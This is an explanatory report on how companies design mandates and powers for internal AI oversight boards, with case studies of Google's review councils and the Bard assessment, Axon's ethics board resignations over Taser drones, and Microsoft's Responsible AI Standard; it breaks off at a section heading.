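# Mandates and functions of internal AI oversight boards in companies

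## What an oversight board is and what a mandate contains

An AI oversight board is a standing group that a company sets up to review the AI it builds or uses. Companies use various names for these groups, including ethics board, review committee and council. Members are usually lawyers, engineers, ethicists and business managers, sometimes with a few outsiders. *Human-Centered AI Maturity Model (HCAI-MM)* (2025), a framework for organisational design, lists their common duties as writing ethical principles, reviewing projects, recommending changes, overseeing the company's AI policies and investigating complaints. An oversight board is separate from the board of directors, the company's legal governing body, which appoints the chief executive and can remove them. Meta's Oversight Board, despite its name, is a different kind of body. It rules on whether particular posts may stay on Meta's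 platforms, and Meta must carry out those rulings, which appear in the board's *Case Decisions and Policy Advisory Opinions*.

An oversight board's mandate sets out its purpose, powers and duties. Companies normally write it in a charter or bylaws. A vague mandate can contribute to a board's early failure. Google's external advisory council on AI lasted eight days in 2019. *Your business needs an A.I. watchdog* (Candelon, Evgeniou and Courtaux, 2022), a commentary by two consultants and a business-school professor, attributes the council's failure partly to uncertainty about which projects it would watch, to whom it would report and which executives would act on its advice.

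### Where the board sits

Shareholders own a company and elect its directors. The directors set priorities, oversee risk and hire a chief executive, who runs the company through managers. Below the managers, product teams build and change the AI systems. An oversight board can sit at almost any level of this structure. It can advise the directors, serve under the chief executive as a committee of senior managers, or work inside one department next to the teams whose products it reviews. It can also be a separate legal entity outside the company, with a contract.

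*How to design an AI ethics board* (Schuett, Reuel and Carlier, 2023) compared outside and inside boards for developers of the most advanced AI systems. Members of an outside board feel less pressure from the company's internal incentives, and a contract can oblige the company to follow their decisions, but they take longer to learn what is happening inside the company. Employees who sit on an inside board know whom to ask, but senior management can disband the board at any time, and a member who argues against a profitable product has little protection. Schuett and colleagues expected few companies to accept an outside board with real power over them.

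Some companies combine the two. The software maker SAP has an external advisory panel and an internal ethics committee, according to *SCOR* (2025), a framework for responsible innovation. *SCOR* also says SAP's reviewers can veto deployments, but it does not clearly distinguish the two groups, so it is weak evidence about which of them, if either, can stop a launch. *Building Data and AI Ethics Committees* (2019), a guide by Northeastern University's ethics institute and the consultancy Accenture, suggests that very large organisations could have several committees for different areas and another above them, perhaps drawn from their members, to keep decisions consistent.

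### Purpose, rights and duties

Schuett and colleagues use the word "responsibility" to cover a board's purpose, the rights it may choose to use, and the duties it must carry out. In practice, a board can easily have one of these without another. If it has the right to examine any product but no duty to examine one, it can go a year without a review and still comply with its charter. Another board may have to review every launch without having the right to see the test results. A board's right to be consulted also has little effect unless somebody else has a duty to consult it.

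They then discuss six responsibilities that a company could give to such a board, singly or together:

- Advising the directors on research priorities, commercial strategy, partnerships, fundraising and mergers. This works best where the board has a direct line to the directors and the directors take risk seriously, because an oversight board can seldom force them to do anything.
- Overseeing model releases and publications. The board could write a general release strategy, for example that the company puts out a smaller model first and a larger one only if no serious misuse follows. It could also examine each release itself.
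- Supporting risk assessments. Members might point out hazards that the assessors missed, try to get round a safety filter or commission an outside test. The danger is that other teams grow careless because they expect the board to catch their mistakes.
- Reviewing risk management, which means asking whether the company's procedures for finding and reducing risks work at all. Internal audit, a function independent of management that reports to the directors, normally does this, so an oversight board adds most where a company has no internal audit.
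- Interpreting ethics principles. Google's principle "be socially beneficial" settles nothing until somebody decides whether the release of an easily misused model would violate it.
- Serving as a contact for whistleblowers. An engineer who finds a severe flaw, and whose superior threatens dismissal, could go to the board, and the board could take the case to the directors. Schuett and colleagues thought this role very promising but delicate enough to "easily make things worse".

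The paper makes modest claims for ethics boards. It says that most of them "support, complement, or duplicate existing efforts", and that the reason to have one is to add a layer of defence when the stakes are high. The paper reasons about design options and uses a handful of known boards as illustrations. It does not measure whether a board with one set of responsibilities prevents more harm than a board with another.

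### Three functions

Candelon and colleagues write that a board should identify risks early, develop guidelines for avoiding them, and monitor systems once they are live.

Pre-launch review starts from a proposal. The Northeastern guide recommends fixed instructions for what a team must submit. Where the main worry is data, the team would explain what it collects, how it stores and anonymises the material, who will have access and for which uses. The review produces either a decision or a report on the issues. Candelon and colleagues also want a named owner for each risk, a procedure for raising the alarm, and a plan of countermeasures that the board signs off. The review has to take place before release, but a company can hold it at the start of a project or just before launch, or have reviewers work alongside the designers throughout. If the review happens in the last week, the product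 is already finished and the launch date set, so the reviewers can ask for little beyond small repairs.

When the board writes rules, it draws on the company's general values, the law and the cases it has already decided to produce standards that product teams can apply without asking anyone. Northeastern gives the example of a financial company that values fairness. The company turns that value into a principle that it will not treat applicants differently because of irrelevant features such as their names or neighbourhoods. It then turns the principle into a concrete commitment to tell applicants, in a prescribed and accessible format, which factors decided their case. The board should write these rules before any particular project begins, and must revisit them whenever a case exposes a gap.

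Post-deployment monitoring uses complaints, incident reports, measurements of the system's behaviour and notices of changes by the product team. The board, or someone acting for it, uses this information to decide whether to leave the system alone, change it, restrict it or withdraw it. This decision recurs for as long as people use the system because of drift. Drift is the gradual change in inputs, users or behaviour that makes an earlier assessment unreliable.

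Schuett and colleagues list six responsibilities, none of which is monitoring a system in use. The board might still learn about a live product indirectly, from whistleblowers or from a review of risk management that finds nobody is monitoring it. The omission fits their subject, since they wrote about developers of frontier models, for whom they regarded the deployment decision as the decisive moment. Candelon and colleagues had in mind ordinary companies whose algorithms go on learning after launch. CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, offers a broader template in *RAI Risk Committee*, one of its reusable governance designs for responsible AI (RAI). The committee establishes the company's decision processes and approves and monitors AI projects at all stages of their life. CSIRO notes that the weakness of so wide a remit is that a company without in-house expertise may have to rely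 on traditional risk managers to judge risks that are new to them.

### Six questions, and a chatbot

Northeastern's guide consists largely of questions that a company should settle before its committee meets. Taken together with Schuett and colleagues' points about resources, they reduce to six that a mandate must answer:

1. Scope: which systems, activities and kinds of harm does it cover?
2. Trigger: what event obliges someone to bring a matter to the board, and who is that someone?
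3. Authority: what may the board decide, and who can overrule it?
4. Access to information: what may it see, and from whom?
5. Resources: how much time, money and expertise does it have?
6. End of duty: when does its responsibility for a system stop?

Suppose an energy supplier launches a chatbot in January to answer customers' questions about their bills. The company's oversight board has reviewed and approved it. The product team then updates the chatbot every month. Some updates change its instructions, one replaces the underlying language model, and the April update lets it grant refunds.

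If the charter defines the board's scope only as "AI products", nobody can tell whether the board approved the chatbot in general or just the January version. Northeastern mentions several ways to define the scope, including by type of technology and by type of activity. A scope of all language models covers the chatbot from the start, while a scope of automated decisions about customers may not cover it until April, when it begins to decide who gets a refund. The charter also needs to define which kinds of harm the board can consider. A board with a mandate for privacy and discrimination may have no standing to object that the chatbot misstates the tariffs.

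The trigger for review is the easiest part of a mandate to leave out, because everyone at the first meeting is thinking about the launch. If the trigger is "new product", the board never reviews the chatbot again. If it is "significant change", someone has to judge what is significant, and unless the charter names another person, this will be the product manager, who has a deadline. Northeastern's guide describes two partial remedies. A company can list activities that always require review, such as using medical data or using AI to decide who is eligible for a benefit. It can also create an expedited route, in which one member looks at a minor case and either clears it or refers it to the full committee. The energy supplier could use the expedited route for a change to the chatbot's wording and require full committee review before letting it issue refunds.

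Suppose the board objects to the refunds three days before the April release. If the charter does not define the board's authority, the team does not know whether the objection is an order or an opinion, and the board does not know whether its silence would count as consent. *Investigating Algorithm Review Boards for Organizational Responsible Artificial Intelligence Governance* (Hadley, Blatecky and Comfort, 2024) reports interviews with 17 practitioners, one of whom, in finance, said that low-risk approvals were nearly instant and complex ones took two weeks to a month. If a review took a month, the board would finish with the April version as the May version arrived. The charter therefore has to state whether a release waits for the review.

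The board's access to information determines what it can know about any of this. The product team could send a one-page summary, or the board could read customer complaints and a sample of conversations itself. Schuett and colleagues warn that a company may withhold or overemphasise facts, deliberately or not, and may bury important ones in long documents. They advise boards to combine sources, and expect the most objective information to come from internal audit and outside assurance firms. If the energy supplier's charter doesn't specify what information the board can access, the people whose work is under review choose what evidence it sees.

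A board's resources limit what it can review. A board that meets four times a year, as Google planned for its council, would face three versions of the chatbot at each meeting, two of which customers would no longer be using. Members who give an hour or two a week cannot read many conversations, and without a budget they cannot pay an outside firm to test the chatbot. If a mandate requires monthly review but provides only quarterly meetings, the reviews will happen quarterly.

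Finally, a mandate specifies when the board's duty ends. If it ends with approval in January, no one on the board is responsible for the chatbot that customers use in July. If it lasts until the company withdraws the chatbot, it is still unclear whether the board oversees the stored conversations, which a team might use to train a successor. The board can write the terms of the next review into the approval itself. *From Battlefield to Boardroom* (2026) proposes that boards of directors keep a decision record that states whether they approved, approved with conditions, deferred, sent back for redesign or rejected, and which events will reopen the matter. The proposal is still untested across organisations, but the same record would suit an oversight board. January's approval could then lapse when the chatbot gains any power over customers' money.

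### Advisory and binding powers

Companies differ most in how much authority they give their boards. An advisory board makes recommendations to the people who decide, while a governing board makes decisions that stand unless a named authority reverses them. In Northeastern's model of a consultation, the project team assesses its own proposal and submits it for expedited or full review, which ends in a report on the ethical issues or a finding that there are no substantial ones. The team may proceed either way. If the board had approval powers, the same steps would end in clearance, clearance with conditions, or a request to revise and resubmit.

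IndiaAI's *Responsible AI Governance Framework*, from the Indian government's AI programme, compares the types in a table. An advisory committee has the advantage of leaving existing power structures alone, but this also leaves the duty to act with the executives, so the committee can become a "talking shop" that finds problems and solves none. A governing committee assures enforcement but can delay adoption, and executives may refuse to join one if they have no legal protection for the decisions they make there. IndiaAI recommends the governing type for organisations with low-risk AI, which is puzzling because the power to stop a launch would seem to matter most where a launch could do serious harm. The framework also describes a third type, a mediating committee, which works on solutions with the teams and builds up expertise but requires new skills and some reorganisation.

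Candelon and colleagues argue firmly for a powerful board. They want a member of the executive committee, ideally the chief risk officer, to chair it and sign off on every AI project, backed by the board's veto. They also want the board to publish its recommendations and whether the company followed them. They model this on the risk function of a commercial bank. They add, without offering evidence, that a stronger board is less likely to become a bottleneck. Their case rests on consulting experience and the bank analogy, which is reasonable because banks have long had to let one part of the firm refuse business that another part wants.

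Schuett and colleagues call a board's decisions binding if the company has a legal obligation to follow them. In 2023 they knew of only one board whose decisions were binding in this sense, Meta's content board, and they thought legal force would be very difficult, if not impossible, to arrange for a board inside a company. Even with a contract between a company and an outside board, the worst legal consequence of ignoring the contract is liability for the breach. Hadley and colleagues asked instead whether a board could stop a project under the organisation's own procedures. Five of the eight boards in their interviews could, by majority or unanimous vote, by consensus or by decision of the co-chairs. These findings are compatible because a board can have a veto under a company's release procedure without legal force, though the veto lasts only as long as senior management keeps that procedure.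 A charter can make the procedure harder to change by naming who may override the board and how. For instance, Schuett and colleagues suggest that the directors might need the same voting majority as the board had.

A board's powers can also differ by subject. Quartz (2026) reported that Meta must follow its content board's decisions on individual cases, but may decline the board's policy recommendations as long as it responds to them. A duty to respond gives a board more power than a purely advisory role but less than binding authority, and a company could easily adopt one for an AI oversight board.

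Some evidence suggests that advisory status is a weakness under commercial pressure. *Ethics Suppression in AI Development* (Frimpong, 2026) compared Google, OpenAI, Meta and Microsoft and concluded that all four had visible ethics structures, often advisory or consultative, that lacked the authority to change strategic decisions significantly when competition was intense. Frimpong worked alone and used only public documents, without interviews or internal records. Such documents are more likely to cover disputes that became public than cases where a board quietly stopped a product. The study is therefore better evidence that companies may disregard advice under pressure than of how often they do so.

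### Why research ethics committees are an imperfect model

Advocates of oversight boards often point to research ethics committees, which Americans call institutional review boards. Since the 1960s these committees have reviewed proposed studies before they begin. They can reject a study or demand changes, and they can also monitor a study and halt it for violations. Northeastern's guide borrows much from them, including written submissions, expedited review and a member from outside the institution who is free of its pressures. But much of the committees' power comes from law. In the United States, federally funded or regulated research on human subjects may not begin without their approval, whereas a company's oversight board has, in most places, only the authority its charter and managers give it. A closer comparison may be the committees for embryonic stem-cell research, which American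 institutions adopted under guidelines from the National Academies, without a federal mandate.

The comparison with research committees is weaker for products that keep changing. A research committee approves a protocol, a detailed plan that covers the number of participants, the consent procedure and the reasons for the experiment. The study follows that plan and ends. The energy supplier's chatbot has no such plan, and each month a new version replaces the one that the board approved. The Ada Lovelace Institute's *Looking before we leap* (2022), a British study based on workshops, interviews and a literature review, found that research committees traditionally evaluate a project once, before it begins, while many harms of AI research become evident only later. Research committees do sometimes review a study again, under long-standing rules that the US Office for Human Research Protections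 explains in its *Continuing Review Guidance* (2010). They can then compare the study with the plan they approved, but a board reviewing a constantly revised product may have no such plan to use.

Research committees are also limited in scope. They exist to protect the people who take part in a study, and an energy supplier's customers have not enrolled in one. Under American federal rules, a committee should not count the possible long-range effects of applying the knowledge gained, such as effects on public policy, among the risks it weighs. This instruction appears in a selection of federal rules provided by Heidelberg University and in the University of Iowa's *IRB 01 Meeting Manual* (2025). The limit makes sense for a body that judges whether a trial treats its volunteers properly, but an AI oversight board is mostly concerned with the effects of putting a system to use. Many data projects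 also escape research review because they involve no direct intervention on a person or rely on public datasets. None of the 17 practitioners whom Hadley and colleagues interviewed thought a research committee was sufficient for governing AI.

The Ada Lovelace Institute proposes reviewing risky research at several stages, such as when researchers collect the data and when they publish. This suits a project with a final stage, but a chatbot updated monthly is in effect published twelve times a year. A company that adopts this approach has to decide for itself which releases its board should review.

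## Google and Axon: reviewers who could advise but not decide

Google's first approach to AI oversight, in 2018, was mostly to let product teams ask for a review. Its employees had just protested against Maven, a project to supply the US Air Force with AI for analysing drone footage. According to MIT Technology Review's *Google appoints an “AI council” to head off controversy* (2019), the fallout from Maven prompted Google to write its AI Principles. These list seven objectives, such as avoiding unfair bias, and four kinds of application that Google promised not to pursue, including weapons and surveillance that violates international norms. Google deliberately kept the principles general and left reviewers to apply them to particular products.

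### Reviews under the AI Principles

By December 2018 Google had given this work to three groups. A responsible innovation team assessed each case first. Its members, some of them part-time, included social scientists, ethicists, human rights specialists and lawyers. Senior experts from across Alphabet, Google's parent company, supplied technical knowledge. A council of senior executives took the hardest cases and those that affected several products. Google later called this council the Advanced Technology Review Council, or ATRC.

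Google's one-page summary, *The AI Principles Review Process*, describes how cases were reviewed. Any team could ask for advice, and the reviewers also looked at research papers and product ideas as they came in. They picked out the relevant principles, estimated the likely benefits and harms, and consulted colleagues who knew about privacy, security or fairness. They also compared the case with earlier ones, much as a court uses precedents. Then they decided whether Google should pursue the application, and recommended tests and changes. On paper, then, the reviewers did more than advise, although executives made the decision if several products might be affected.

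Google's trigger for review was weaker. In its *An update on our work in responsible innovation*, a team about to launch a product "can request" a review, which leaves the choice with the people whose launch a review might delay. Google counted more than 100 reviews in the first six months. Business Insider reported that these did not include Dragonfly, a censored search engine Google was developing for China, and that Google did not immediately explain why. Other parts of the company used different triggers. By 2021, a Privacy Advisory Council examined every project for privacy problems. In health, any employee could take a question to an informal "café" at any stage of a project, and the hardest questions went on to a Health Ethics Committee.

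The system had grown by then. Google's *2021 AI Principles Progress Update* (2021) describes three tiers: specialists inside the product teams, then the central team and several specialised committees, and the ATRC at the top. Google Cloud, which sells computing services to other companies, had one committee for its own products and another for custom projects that customers proposed. The custom-project committee had four senior executives, who all had to agree.

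Google Cloud's best-documented refusal concerned credit. In 2019 its product committee decided that a tool for judging creditworthiness, built with the data and technology of the day, could disadvantage people because of their race or gender. It reached the same conclusion when it reviewed the question in mid-2020. That September a financial firm asked for help in deciding whom to lend to. Google Cloud expected AI credit scoring to become a market worth billions of dollars a year, according to Reuters' *Voice mimicry and mind control* (2021), but in October an ethics committee voted unanimously to turn the firm down. It also adopted a policy of refusing all such work until researchers had made progress on the bias, so sales staff knew in advance that similar deals would be refused. Reuters puts about 20 managers, social scientists and engineers on the committee that reviewed deals, while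 Google's own report lists four executives, but both accounts agree that the work stopped.

Google handled face recognition similarly. In 2018 the ATRC confirmed a proposal by Google Cloud's reviewers not to sell a general-purpose face recognition service that customers could build into their own software. Several years later it approved a much narrower service that recognises celebrities. The ATRC also held back new products that infer emotions from faces, partly because people in different cultures associate expressions with different feelings. That decision led one of Google Cloud's committees to re-examine an existing service, which had sorted photographs into joy, sorrow, anger and surprise since 2015. Customers had been using it for about six years by then, and few charters provide for this kind of post-deployment review.

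In 2021 the ATRC considered large language models, the systems behind chatbots. It allowed research to continue cautiously and ruled that Google should not launch any such model without a full AI Principles review, though it did not require the review to be favourable.

Google chose which decisions to make public, so they don't show how often its reviewers stopped something. In 2018 it said it had held back a small number of products, and in later years most reviews ended in approval once the team had made the suggested changes. The refusals do show that internal committees can turn down profitable work. According to Reuters, the panels responsible were made up of executives or other leaders. Their decisions bound the company partly because the members already had the authority to make them.

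### The external council of 2019

On 26 March 2019, Google also announced the Advanced Technology External Advisory Council, whose eight members included a behavioural economist, a philosopher, a former diplomat and several AI researchers. Google's announcement, *An external advisory council to help advance the responsible development of AI* (2019), promised four meetings that year and a published report on the discussions. On 4 April, before the first meeting, Google added a note to the top of the announcement saying it was ending the council.

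A dispute over its members ended the council. Critics objected to Dyan Gibbens, the head of a drone company, because of Maven. They objected more strongly to Kay Coles James, president of the Heritage Foundation, a conservative think tank, over her positions on LGBTQ rights and the foundation's statements on climate change. One employee wrote on an internal forum that James did not deserve a "Google-legitimized platform", according to MIT Technology Review's *Google's AI council faces blowback over a conservative member*. A public letter against her appointment soon had 855 employee signatures. The number had reached 2,300 by the time the council closed, according to AI Business' *Google's AI Ethics Board Closes After One Week*. Another member had declined the invitation within a week, Bloomberg's *Google Scraps New AI Ethics Council After Outcry* reported.

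The council's vague task was a separate problem. Google asked it to consider "some of Google's most complex challenges" under the AI Principles. Kent Walker, then Google's chief legal officer, said the council would write reports on whether projects broke the principles, but would have no set agenda and no veto. ITPro's *Google launches advisory board to help it develop ethical AI* quotes him as wanting to "see what agenda they want to set". Google did not specify in the announcement which projects the members could ask to see, or whether it would have to answer their reports.

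The members had a more definite assignment. Joanna Bryson (2019), a computer scientist on the council, recalled in *What We Lost When We Lost Google ATEAC* that they were to spend their whole first meeting testing a face recognition policy that Google had drafted. She reckoned that this would take at least a quarter of the time Google expected from them. Eight outsiders can do useful work on a draft policy in a day, even without a veto, but they could not have overseen Google's projects in general. Kelsey Piper of Vox, quoted in AI Business, called membership an "unpaid, toothless position" and doubted that anyone could come to understand Google's work in four meetings.

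Candelon and colleagues blame the council's failure partly on uncertainty about its task. The dispute over its members fits the order of events better, because the council closed before anybody could test what it was allowed to do. The vague task may still have made that dispute worse. If Google had announced a panel to examine its face recognition policy, it could have defended each appointment by pointing to the person's knowledge of the subject. Without a defined job, an appointment looked more like an honour, which is how the employees who signed the letter treated it.

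### The Bard assessment

The internal reviews continued and were still delaying products in 2022. Google's *2022 AI Principles Progress Update* (2022) gives the example of Imagen, a model that makes pictures from written descriptions. At first Google blocked it from depicting people, even in employee tests. Some testers complained, since competitors' models had no such limit. Researchers then generated 20,000 artificial faces and confirmed that an existing filter could recognise the realistic ones, so Google allowed pictures of people without photorealistic faces. It still withheld Imagen from the public because the model tended to reproduce stereotypes about skin colour and about which jobs men and women do. LaMDA, the language model first used in Google's chatbot Bard, went through eleven reviews.

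That year Google also gave its reviewers a more formal method. They were to calculate risk by multiplying the size of a harm by its likelihood and frequency. They first estimated the inherent risk, meaning the risk without safeguards. They also had to weigh the harm of not launching, for example when a medical tool might help doctors diagnose a disease. A review could end in approval, approval with recommendations, or a substantial redesign.

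OpenAI released ChatGPT in November 2022. In an April 2023 Bloomberg article, preserved in the AI Incident Database, Google employees said the company's leaders had declared a "code red" by December and become more willing to take risks. The leaders reportedly reasoned that the public might forgive a product's faults if Google called it an experiment. According to 9to5Google's summary of the article, AI ethics staff said they were disempowered and had been told not to get in the way of generative AI tools. A Google spokesperson replied that the company was continuing to invest in the teams that apply its AI Principles.

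The New York Times made the dispute over the Bard assessment public, and Business Insider retold its account. In March 2023, two reviewers recommended in a risk evaluation that Google block Bard's release. They were concerned that the chatbot made false or dangerous statements and thought it was not ready despite its safeguards. The newspaper's sources said that Jen Gennai, the director of the responsible innovation group, then removed the recommendation from the document and played down the risks.

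Gennai told Business Insider that she had added to the reviewers' list of risks and then sent the analysis to a committee of senior product, research and business leaders, who decided that a limited experimental launch was appropriate. Her description of the committee matches the ATRC. The two accounts conflict over whether the document made Bard look safer than the reviewers thought it was. Both can otherwise be right, since someone can add risks to a list and also delete the recommendation at the end. Without both versions of the document, an outsider cannot tell how much the executives knew about the reviewers' conclusion.

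In both versions, the two reviewers could make recommendations, but the executives decided. Google could also launch Bard without breaking the ATRC's 2021 rule, because a review had taken place.

### Google's reviewers after Bard

Google had begun to move its reviewers before Bard's launch. In 2022 it transferred the responsible innovation team to its Office of Compliance and Integrity, which serves the whole company. In 2023 it began to merge AI reviews into enterprise risk management, the system a large company uses to track risks of all kinds. According to Google's *AI Principles Progress Update 2023* (2023), AI Principles reviews more than doubled that year, to over 500, and covered all generative AI projects. A company-wide process compared early designs with the principles and with existing and expected laws.

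This fixed how reviews were triggered, at least for generative AI, since they no longer depended on a team's request. It may also have made the reviewers' judgement harder to distinguish from the rest of the launch process, because the ethics review now sat alongside technical safety tests and the standard privacy and security checks. The outcome of a review could also change with the market. Google had kept photorealistic faces out of Imagen in 2022. A year later, after discussing deepfakes and small businesses' need for pictures, it agreed to make realistic images of people available with filters and testing.

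By February 2026 the arrangement had different names, and Google's *Progress Report* (2026) lists neither the responsible innovation team nor the ATRC among the company's governance forums. The Launch Review forum at Google DeepMind, the company's main AI laboratory, approves the release of new models. Products built on the models go through a separate launch system, with central expert reviews of risk and several forums for particular kinds of application. A product might therefore need its own approval even if the forum has already approved the model it uses.

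The Launch Review forum has the power to decide, which the two Bard reviewers lacked. Google describes the forum only briefly and does not name its members or anyone who could overrule them, so an outsider cannot judge how independent it is of the people who want to release the model. Google also monitors its products after launch through user feedback, logs and automated checks, but does not say whether a model can return to the forum because of the results.

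Google has a separate council, the AGI Futures Council, for longer-term questions about artificial general intelligence (AGI), roughly AI that can match people across most kinds of intellectual work. The council only makes recommendations to Google's senior management and Alphabet's board of directors, but its members come from those same two groups. Its advisory role therefore limits it less than it would limit outsiders, because members who are persuaded by a recommendation can vote for it as directors or carry it out as managers.

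### Axon's ethics board and the Taser drone

Axon makes Taser stun guns and body cameras for the police. Its AI Ethics Board consisted of outsiders, including academics, lawyers, activists and former police officials, who advised the company on the ethics of its products. Former members say the board had 12 members in 2022, although Henriquez (2022), in *Axon Ethics Board members resign after company announces plans*, counted 13. Axon had committed to consulting the board but did not have to follow its advice.

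The arrangement had some effect for several years. In 2019 the board concluded that face recognition was not reliable enough for police body cameras, and Axon agreed to leave it out for the time being. In the *Statement of Resigning Axon AI Ethics Board Members* (2022), published by the Policing Project at New York University, nine members wrote that they had for a time seen their influence in some of the company's decisions.

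The board then spent more than a year on Project ION, a Taser that could be mounted on a drone or robot. In May 2022 it voted 8 to 4 against a pilot programme, according to the Policing Project's *ION Takeaways*, a report by the former members. The majority was concerned, among other things, that Axon had not considered all the possible safety risks, the Washington Examiner's *Company ethics board members resign over plan to arm drones with Tasers* reported.

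Later that month a gunman attacked Robb Elementary School in Uvalde, Texas. About a week later, Axon announced that it would develop the drone anyway, for a different purpose. It planned to station Taser drones and live-streaming surveillance cameras in schools and other places at risk of mass shootings. The board had never reviewed this use. Rick Smith, Axon's founder and chief executive, compared the drones to fire sprinklers, which can prevent a catastrophe or reduce its effects before firefighters arrive. The Markup's *Axon's Ethics Board Resigned Over Taser-Armed Drones* (2023) reports both the comparison and the board's long work on the earlier proposal.

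On 6 June nine members resigned. In Policing Project's *Axon Ethics Board Members Resign Over Company’s Plan to Build Taser-Equipped Drones* (2022), they accused Axon of bypassing its commitment to consult them. They also thought the drones had no realistic chance of solving the problem of mass shootings, and that the cameras would harm communities of colour and others whom the police already watch too closely. Futurism quotes their conclusion that Axon had "fundamentally failed to embrace the values" they had tried to instil.

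Smith defended the announcement as a way to "initiate a conversation" about a possible solution, according to Fronteras Desk's *Axon halts plans for Taser drone as 9 on ethics board resign*. He said the discussion had helped the company understand the issues better, and that Axon was pausing the project to consult more widely. If he wanted a conversation, the obvious place to start was the board, which had already studied the drone for a year and could have met before the announcement. Smith might reply that a majority of the board had just rejected a much smaller step, and that after Uvalde he wanted to hear from the public as well.

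The pause came on the day of the resignations. EFF (2022), a digital-rights group whose surveillance litigation director had sat on the board, credited the pause to the members who resigned and the people who had protested on social media. When the former members published their reasons for voting against Project ION, they described Axon as still pushing for weapons of this kind. The Markup reported that by September 2023 Axon had bought a company that makes military drones. Axon replaced the board with an Ethics and Equity Advisory Council, which is also advisory.

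### Would a binding vote have changed the outcome?

A veto, the obvious remedy in both cases, would not by itself have stopped Axon from announcing drones for schools. The board voted on a pilot programme in May 2022, but it had not considered the plan for school drones that Smith announced in June. Even if the board's votes had been binding, Axon could have argued that this one did not apply. To stop the announcement, the board would also have needed a scope that covered armed drones for any purpose and a charter that required Axon to bring a new use to the board before making it public. With those two provisions, even an advisory board would have learned of the plan and could have objected before it was announced.

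Smith could then have gone ahead anyway, but a veto would have made some difference, because he would have had to break the company's rules, change them, or ask whoever could override the board. If that power belonged to the directors, Smith would first have had to persuade them, in the days after a school shooting, when they would have known about the recent 8 to 4 vote against the drone. They might well have agreed, but the delay alone could have mattered, since Smith changed course within days of hearing the objections.

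The members also put pressure on Axon by resigning publicly, which worked faster than their vote had. But Axon lost most of its board, and each member could resign only once. Resigning is easier for outside experts with other careers than for employees. The two reviewers who opposed Bard worked for Google, and their objection became public through people who spoke to a newspaper.

If the two reviewers at Google had held a veto, it would have halted Bard in March 2023 until they changed their minds or were overruled, probably by the same committee of senior leaders that approved the launch. Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence, made a similar point about the external council in KQED's *Tech Giants' Initiatives to Address AI Ethics Concerns Under Scrutiny*, saying that a company's chief executive ultimately decides which advice on AI ethics to adopt. Google's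 executives had a strong reason to launch under a "code red", so a veto held by two employees probably would not have lasted long. Google could have reversed it, narrowed the reviewers' mandate or given the next assessment to someone else.

Yet Google's credit-scoring committee refused work in a market that the company valued in billions, and the refusal held. That committee included managers, and no competitor had just released a product that frightened Google's leadership. Binding power seems to work in ordinary periods, when senior management disagrees with a particular decision but still wants the committee to exist. It protects much less when management has decided that the committee's whole approach to risk is outdated. This conclusion is tentative because the Axon and Bard cases, like those in Frimpong's comparison, are disputes that became public.

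A smaller change might have helped more in Bard's case. If the New York Times's sources were right, the executives received an assessment without the reviewers' recommendation. Google could have required the reviewers' text to reach the committee unedited, with Gennai's comments attached, and required the committee to write down its reasons for launching against their advice. The executives could still have approved Bard the same day, but they would have known that two reviewers had recommended against it.

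## Microsoft: written rules, referral of sensitive uses and a joint release board

Microsoft's company-wide rulebook, the Responsible AI Standard, sets out what teams must assess before release and which cases they must refer to a central office. In Google's early system, by contrast, reviews often began at a product team's request. The Microsoft rulebook remains in use after several rewrites. Microsoft also set up a joint board with OpenAI, whose models it was building into its own products, to review the most capable models before release. The board is known mainly for a test that Microsoft reportedly ran without its approval.

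### Aether and the Office of Responsible AI

Microsoft created the Aether (AI, Ethics, and Effects in Engineering and Research) committee in 2017. Its members are researchers, engineers and other specialists who study difficult questions about AI and advise senior management. Eric Horvitz, a senior Microsoft researcher who helped to found the committee, said in 2018 that the company had given up significant sales because of its advice.

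In 2019 Microsoft added the Office of Responsible AI, a permanent unit that writes the company's rules and reviews high-risk uses. Aether, a committee of experts who also have other work, could assess whether software can detect sadness in a face, for example, and the Office could then write a rule about when a team may sell such software. Separating the two jobs was also practical, because hundreds of teams a year now refer cases for review and Aether would struggle to keep up.

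Microsoft's *Responsible AI Transparency Report 2026* (2026) describes a Responsible AI Council that meets quarterly under Brad Smith, the company's president, and Kevin Scott, its chief technology officer. Its members are corporate vice presidents from every part of the business. Below them, leaders in each division put policy changes into practice, and "champions" inside the product groups help teams apply the rules. The people who run the programme also meet regularly with a committee of the board of directors. Microsoft describes the council as overseeing the programme as a whole. Its members are senior enough to stop almost any product, but they cannot settle many individual launches in four meetings a year.

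The Office still runs the reviews. In 2025 it also started an Emerging Technologies programme, which gives early guidance on capabilities the rules may not yet cover, such as chatbots that remember their users and agents that operate a computer. Microsoft does not mention Aether in this description of its governance. The committee may still exist, but other groups now do work that would once have suited it. For instance, a centre within Microsoft Research studies whether common safety tests measure what they are supposed to.

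### The Responsible AI Standard

Microsoft's Responsible AI Standard starts from six values, which the company's *Responsible AI Transparency Report* (2024) lists as transparency, accountability, fairness, inclusiveness, reliability and safety, and privacy and security. Microsoft wrote the first version of the Standard in 2019 and a second in 2022. The second version divides the values into 17 goals and sets requirements for each, so a product team can find out what it has to do before a reviewer looks at its work.

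Some of the rules came from difficult cases. Microsoft (2022) cites Custom Neural Voice, which produces a synthetic voice that sounds almost like the original speaker. After a sensitive-use review, Microsoft restricted who could buy the service, defined the acceptable uses, and added technical checks to confirm that the speaker was taking part. It also stopped offering open-ended access to software that infers emotions from faces, partly because scientists do not agree on what emotions are. Google's executives held back similar products for related reasons.

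Microsoft then went further and decided to examine every system that claims to infer people's emotional states, whatever technology it uses. A rule limited to face analysis would have missed a product that judged a caller's mood from their voice. Because the broader rule applies to what a system claims to do, it is harder to avoid by changing the system's design.

Microsoft had to keep adding to its Responsible AI Standard as the technology changed. It wrote requirements for generative AI in 2023 and issued guidance on memory, computer use and autonomous agents over the next two years. It then rebuilt the whole document, with contributions from more than 80 employees in over 30 teams. The new version has a Developer Chapter for the AI that Microsoft makes and, for the first time, a Deployer Chapter for third-party AI applications that it uses or makes available to customers.

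Microsoft's requirements now come in two types. Core requirements apply to every model, every platform on which customers build, and every finished application. Scenario requirements apply only in particular circumstances, such as when a system acts as an agent. Microsoft can add a new scenario without rewriting the others. One recent addition, the Sensitive Interactions Policy, covers chatbots that hold open-ended conversations and remember their users between sessions. Teams must use techniques that prevent the chatbot from behaving as if it were human and set limits that help users avoid emotional entanglement, with stronger protection for young people.

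Under this design, a team that misclassifies its product can miss a whole set of requirements. Microsoft tries to prevent this by asking employees a few factual questions and using the answers to direct them automatically to the rules that apply. It has also added quality checks on the results. Factual questions are a sensible choice because a product manager with a deadline has less room to give a convenient answer to "Does it remember users between conversations?" than to "Is the risk significant?"

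### One requirement, from principle to form

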